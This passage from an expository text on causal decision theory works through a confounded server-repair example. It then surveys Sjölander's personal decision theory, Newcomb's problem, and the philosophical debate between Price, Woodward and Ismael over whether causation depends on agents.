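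Suppose an engineer has only the original repair log and considers the three data centres that could have produced it:

| Hypothesis | Her credence | Chance of recovery after a restart | Chance of recovery after a wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden severity | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| No effect | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Weighting the chances by her credences gives 0.628 for restarting and 0.643 for waiting, so she waits. She is sure that restarting wouldn't repair 62.8% of servers, since none of her hypotheses gives that rate. The 0.628 figure combines her beliefs about the data centre with the chances in each hypothesis, and it is still the right number for her to act on.

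If the hidden-severity hypothesis is true, waiting lowers the engineer's chance of recovery from each fault by 0.15. Her choice to wait was still rational because it was the best one given what she believed. A colleague who restarts servers on a hunch would get better results, but with less justification. Learning which hypothesis is true would raise the engineer's expected recovery rate from 0.643 to 0.688, so it could be rational for her to wait but irrational to turn down a trial that requires few resources.

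CDT puts no conditions on where credences come from. An engineer who was 99% sure of the coin toss without having asked any operators would also follow the theory by waiting. We can therefore criticise a planner's estimate for being false or, separately, for being poorly supported.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often blur the distinction between subjective and objective probability. He says they call the probabilities in their formulas subjective but rarely explain how these relate to the facts. One of his examples is a 2016 paper in which Christopher Hitchcock says he will not take pains to distinguish the two.

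### When agents agree

If the log records severity, two engineers who accept the conditions for back-door adjustment will both calculate 0.70 for restarting. If their answers differ by more than rounding, at least one of them has made a mistake. But agreement doesn't make the assumptions true, since two engineers who assume that nothing influenced the operators will also agree, on 0.58.

Data can bring people with different initial beliefs closer to agreement if their hypotheses predict different data. Suppose one engineer gives hidden severity a credence of 0.9 and the coin toss 0.1, while another does the reverse. Both hypotheses predict the same log, so after ten million entries the engineers disagree as much as before. Suppose they then run a trial in which 70 of 100 restarted servers and 55 of 100 others recover. These results are about 3,100 times as probable under hidden severity as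 under the coin toss, so the second engineer's credence in hidden severity rises from 0.1 to 0.997. If people who have studied the same log carefully still disagree, the reason may be that the log doesn't identify the effect.

Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021), in *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*, give a physical account of how agents come to agree about causes. They imagine a machine with an actuator that acts on the world, a sensor that the world acts on, and a learning device. Each time the machine acts, the learning device predicts what the sensor will record, compares the prediction with the record and corrects its model. Evans and colleagues argue that machines with the same sensors, actuators and learning methods should attribute the same causal relations to the same system, apart from errors due to noise. They regard this agreement as a kind of objectivity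 that doesn't require human beings.

Their argument explains how agents can come to agree, but those agents can all be wrong. The gamblers in the casino example act for themselves, yet if they relied on diaries of their play, they would all make the same wrong estimate of what each machine pays when a player chooses at random. Planners trained on other people's logs can agree even more easily, since none of them has acted.

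### Which faults, and which variables

A restart adds 0.20 to the chance of recovery for severe faults and 0.10 for mild ones. Each of these figures answers a different question:

| Faults in question | Effect of a restart |
|---|---|
| Severe | +0.20 |
| Mild | +0.10 |
| All faults in this data centre | +0.15 |
| Faults that the operators would choose to restart | +0.18 |
| All faults in a data centre where 90% are severe | +0.19 |

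The figures are consistent. Statisticians call the group that a rate describes its reference class, and a single fault belongs to many such groups. The useful group for a decision is the faults that match everything the planner can observe beforehand, as long as there are enough data to estimate the effect in that group. Suppose a restart does as much harm as losing 0.12 of a recovery. A planner that can't observe severity gains 0.03 per fault by always restarting. A planner that can observe it does better by restarting only for severe faults, gaining 0.08 in half of all cases, or an average of 0.04 per fault. The planner that can't observe severity is still right to use 0.15.

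The average of 0.15 could be wrong for another data centre, because it depends on the local mix of faults. The separate figures for severe and mild faults would still apply if the two centres differed only in that mix. Estimates for narrower groups can therefore carry over better, but they are based on fewer cases. The narrowest group is a single fault, and nobody can observe its outcome under both actions, which is why Philip Dawid rejects comparing such pairs of outcomes as a basis for decisions.

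The answer also depends on how the engineer defines the variables. Suppose the log uses "restart" for both soft reboots, which would repair 60% of servers, and power cycles, which would repair 80%. If operators used each half the time regardless of the fault, the repair rate for "restart" would be 70%, but software that only performs power cycles would achieve 80%. MacDermott and colleagues require a causal model to specify how to measure and intervene on each variable, and the word "restart" alone specifies neither.

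James Woodward, a leading defender of the view that causal relations are objective, accepts this kind of dependence. Evans and colleagues report that he thinks whether and how variables are causally related is objective once we have chosen them. They add that an agent's abilities limit which variables it can use. For example, a planner that can't cut the power has no use for an estimate of what a power cycle would do.

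Woodward also allows that people's interests affect which causes they mention. If a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, nobody blames a stranger in a distant city, although the patient would have survived if the stranger had brought the drug. People don't treat that visit as a serious possibility. But their interests don't change whether the antibiotics would have saved the patient.

### Personal decision theory

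Sjölander takes the narrowest possible group, a single agent, as the basis of a new decision theory. He starts from a structural causal model and defines an agent as one complete setting of the model's noise terms, written ε. Objective expectations are averages over the whole population of agents. He then adds two variables: M, which contains an agent's beliefs about the world, and D, which is the decision theory the agent follows. This allows him to define three theories by what the agent maximises according to M:

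| Theory | What the agent maximises | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential (EDT) | E(U \| A = a) | Average utility among people who do a |
| Causal (CDT) | E(U(a)) | Average utility if everyone did a |
| Personal (PDT) | E(U(a, ε) \| ε) | The agent's own utility if she did a |

Sjölander compares the theories by imagining a policy-maker who can get the whole population to adopt one of them, for example through education. A theory's score is the average utility that would result. This measure applies to the theories themselves, whereas the expectations in the table only rank acts. In the smoking lesion example, where smoking is harmless and worth 1, a population of causal theorists would smoke and have an average utility of −4, while evidentialists who relied on the statistics would abstain and average −5.

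The three theorems he proves all assume that agents have correct beliefs about the quantity their theory tells them to maximise. The second and third also assume that a theory affects utility only through the acts it recommends, which would be false if, say, following CDT made people unhappily introspective.

1. Everyone who follows EDT chooses the same act, and everyone who follows CDT chooses the same act, though the two acts may differ.
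2. CDT does at least as well as any theory that leads everyone to choose the same act, so it does at least as well as EDT.
3. PDT does at least as well as any other theory.

The advantage of PDT over CDT comes from the inequality

$$E\bigl[\max_a U(a,\varepsilon)\bigr] \;\ge\; \max_a E\bigl[U(a,\varepsilon)\bigr]$$

The left side is the average score when each agent takes the act that is best for her, and the right side is the average when everyone takes the act that is best on average. Suppose 60% of people score 1 by smoking and 0 by abstaining, and the other 40% score 0 by smoking and 1 by abstaining. Under CDT everyone smokes and the average score is 0.6, whereas under PDT each person does what suits them and the average is 1.

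### What the theorems assume about knowledge

PDT is optimal only if agents know how each act would turn out for them personally. With that knowledge, choosing the best act unsurprisingly works. If people in the example were confident about which group they belonged to but right only 55% of the time, PDT would average 0.55, below CDT's 0.6.

In the repair example, a planner would need to know both potential outcomes of every fault, and could then repair every server that either action would fix. If a single quality, stubbornness, decides what happens under both actions, the planner would repair 70% of servers, the same as by always restarting. Under the alternative model from the discussion of counterfactuals, it would repair 90%. An engineer can't tell the two models apart using any log or trial, and so can't find out how many more servers the planner would repair with the extra knowledge.

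Most causal theorists would also deny that their theory concerns population averages. Lewis's hypotheses are about what the agent's own acts would bring about, and the formula MacDermott and colleagues give for CDT conditions on what she has observed. A causal theorist who knew she was allergic to a drug would not take it just because it helps the average patient. If she knew the outcome of each act in her own case, she would choose as PDT recommends. The third theorem therefore compares agents with different amounts of information rather than different rules for using it. Sjölander suspects that some authors already understand CDT in the personal way, but he found no clear statement of that interpretation.

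Evidentialists have a similar complaint, because each wants the probability of cancer given that she herself smokes, not the frequency among smokers in general. The policy-maker's intervention makes the general figure even less useful, because once everyone has adopted EDT and stopped smoking, there are no smokers to average over. Sjölander acknowledges a "touch of circularity" in assuming that evidentialists' beliefs about this average are correct, since the average depends on acts that those beliefs determine. He replies that an agent's beliefs exist before her act and help to cause it. That explains the order of events, but it leaves open what the average utility of smokers is when nobody smokes.

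He also argues that causal and evidential expectations coincide for an individual agent. They do if she knows the result of every act, but otherwise they can differ, because her choice may be evidence about something she doesn't know.

The comparison between CDT and EDT depends just as heavily on correct beliefs. If every engineer wrongly believes that the repair log is free of confounding, followers of both theories will wait and recover 55% of servers. We can still calculate such results because the framework represents beliefs and facts separately. An engineer who installs the same software on thousands of servers is in much the same position as the policy-maker, and can ask how a decision rule would perform with the estimates it will actually have.

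### When changing the theory changes the prediction

Sjölander applies the same measure to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller prize behind. Let x be the small prize and z the large one. The average result of having everyone adopt theory d is

$$E(U(d)) = x\,P(\text{takes both} \mid do(d)) + z\,\bigl[1-P(\text{predicted to take both} \mid do(d))\bigr]$$

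Followers of CDT take both boxes, and so do followers of PDT. Followers of EDT take one, provided that the predictor is accurate enough for the prizes involved. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-box prediction when the population adopts CDT instead of EDT. CDT then gains x from the second box and loses zΔ from the opaque one, so it does better than EDT when

$$\Delta < \frac{x}{z}$$

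With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001. If adopting CDT makes a two-box prediction even one percentage point more likely, agents lose $10,000 on average to gain $1,000.

The result depends on whether the theory influences the prediction, which can't be determined from the predictor's accuracy alone. A predictor might use only age, sex and education, and be accurate because these traits are related to how people decide. Teaching everyone CDT would leave its predictions unchanged, so Δ would be zero and the average agent would be $1,000 better off than under EDT. If the predictor uses people's eye movements or brain activity, it can detect the change in how they think, and Δ may be large.

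Here the theory affects utility through the prediction as well as through the agent's act. This breaks the assumption behind the second and third theorems, so PDT is not guaranteed to be optimal. A theory under which people randomise can do better than any of the three. Suppose the predictor expects people to take both boxes only if they are more likely than not to do so. Someone who takes both 49% of the time then always finds the million and averages $1,000,490.

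### Whether causation depends on agents

Bertrand Russell observed that the closest thing to causal relations in physics is a set of laws connecting whole states of the world, and that these laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time. *Causation, perspective and agency* reports that Nancy Cartwright agreed with him about the physics but argued that agents need specifically causal information to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. If agents are the ones who need causal information, causation might depend on them in some way.

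Peter Menzies and Huw Price argued in 1993 that causation resembles colour. On a familiar view, an object is red if it would look red to a normal observer in normal conditions. Menzies and Price held that people similarly understand causes through their experience of doing one thing to bring about another. Their view allows that there were causes before there were agents, just as sunsets had colour before anyone saw them, because people apply their present concepts to the distant past in both cases. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014) prefers to present the view as an explanation of why creatures like us think in causal terms, and leaves aside what causation is.

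Price (2005) argues that causes seem to come before their effects because of the standpoint we take when we make decisions. On his account, someone making a decision treats some matters as open to her choice and holds everything else fixed. She must hold fixed anything she could know before choosing, because she can't already know something she has yet to decide. We can know about the past when we choose, so we hold it fixed and treat the future as open.

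Agents with a different standpoint would then distinguish causes from effects differently. Price imagines creatures in a region of the universe where entropy, a measure of disorder, increases in the opposite direction of time. They would remember what we call the future and try to influence what we call the past, so the events we call effects would be causes to them. Price thinks neither side would be mistaken. He compares them to two peoples who each call the other foreigners. Foreigners are real, but who counts as one depends on who is speaking.

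Woodward and other interventionists define causation without mentioning agents. An intervention on X is a change in X that can affect Y only through X. It can come from a person, a randomising device or an accident of nature. X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. On this view, people developed the concept of causation because they wanted to manipulate things, but the relations they discovered would exist even if nobody could use them. Woodward finds it magical to suppose that our interest in manipulating something creates the connection we exploit.

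He also argues that free action is the wrong basis for a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* develops this point. Suppose an experimenter freely gives patients a useless drug, and they recover because of the placebo effect. Recovery follows the experimenter's free acts, but taking the drug doesn't cause it. Price accepts the point and compares it to learning that a tie looks a different colour under shop lighting. In both cases we correct our first judgement, and he sees no reason why an account that starts from agency can't include such corrections.

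Price answers the charge of subjectivity by arguing that interventionists depend on a standpoint too. They believe that causes precede effects even in distant galaxies, where nobody will ever intervene. He imagines a region that we could reach only through one of two wormholes, one of which reverses the direction of time relative to the other. What we could manipulate there would depend on which wormhole we used. An interventionist who insists that causation has one true direction in that region has to explain how anyone could know what it is.

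Ismael (2015), in *How do causes depend on us?*, partly agrees with both sides. She accepts Price's view that facts about us explain why we have causal concepts and why they point from past to future. But she argues that this doesn't make a causal claim partly about the speaker, the way a claim about what is nearby is. The reversed creatures may use the word "cause" for another relation. When Ismael put such cases to students and friends, most had no strong intuitions and the rest were divided. She takes this to suggest that ordinary usage doesn't settle the question, since people have never needed to talk to such creatures.

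Ismael compares causation to simultaneity. Physicists discovered that whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on a frame of reference, but people can use the word "simultaneous" without knowing this. The direction of causation could depend on a temporal orientation in the same way. Ismael admits that she must then describe the underlying structure, which has no direction of its own, and that it is hard to find a shared account of it in the literature.

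DeWitt (2026), in *Pragmatist Realism about Causation*, defends a position close to hers. He argues that human concerns and practices help us identify causes, but that the causal relation itself doesn't depend on anyone's perspective. He considers Ismael's view consistent with this. The position seems sufficient for the repair example. People care about restarts because they can carry them out, but they don't decide how many servers would recover.

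### What the dispute means for a planner

Operators, engineers and planners all learn about the past and act to affect the future, so none of them has the reversed standpoint that Price describes. He accepts that people who share a standpoint can be right or wrong about causes. A planner's prediction of 58% recovery after restarts is wrong on both his view and Woodward's, and the same trial would show the error.

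Differences between ordinary agents matter more in practice. The planner's controls may not match those of the people in its data, and Evans and colleagues would expect this mismatch to matter. Suppose the planner's restart command also alerts a technician, who does the actual repair. A randomised trial would correctly show that issuing the command helps, so the planner should issue it even if restarting does nothing by itself. But an engineer who concluded that restarts repair servers, and switched off the alerts to save money, would lose the benefit. As with a placebo, the planner only needs to know the effect of the command it can give, but an engineer redesigning the system needs to know which part of the command causes the repair.

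Woodward distinguishes three kinds of agent by how widely they apply what they learn. The first understands only that its own actions have reliable effects. The second recognises that the same relation holds when other agents act, and the third recognises that it also holds in nature when nobody acts. Price endorses this distinction almost without qualification and regards it as an improvement on his earlier work with Menzies.

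A planner of the first kind would have to learn the effects of restarting for itself. To learn from the operators' log, it has to assume that a restart does the same thing whoever orders it. To learn from an accident, it has to assume that this holds even when nobody orders the restart. Suppose a brief power cut restarts every server in a building, whether its fault is severe or mild. With the usual mix of faults, about 70% of the faulty servers should recover. The log hid this figure because the operators chose which servers to restart. The estimate would be too low if the power cut also damaged some of the disks.
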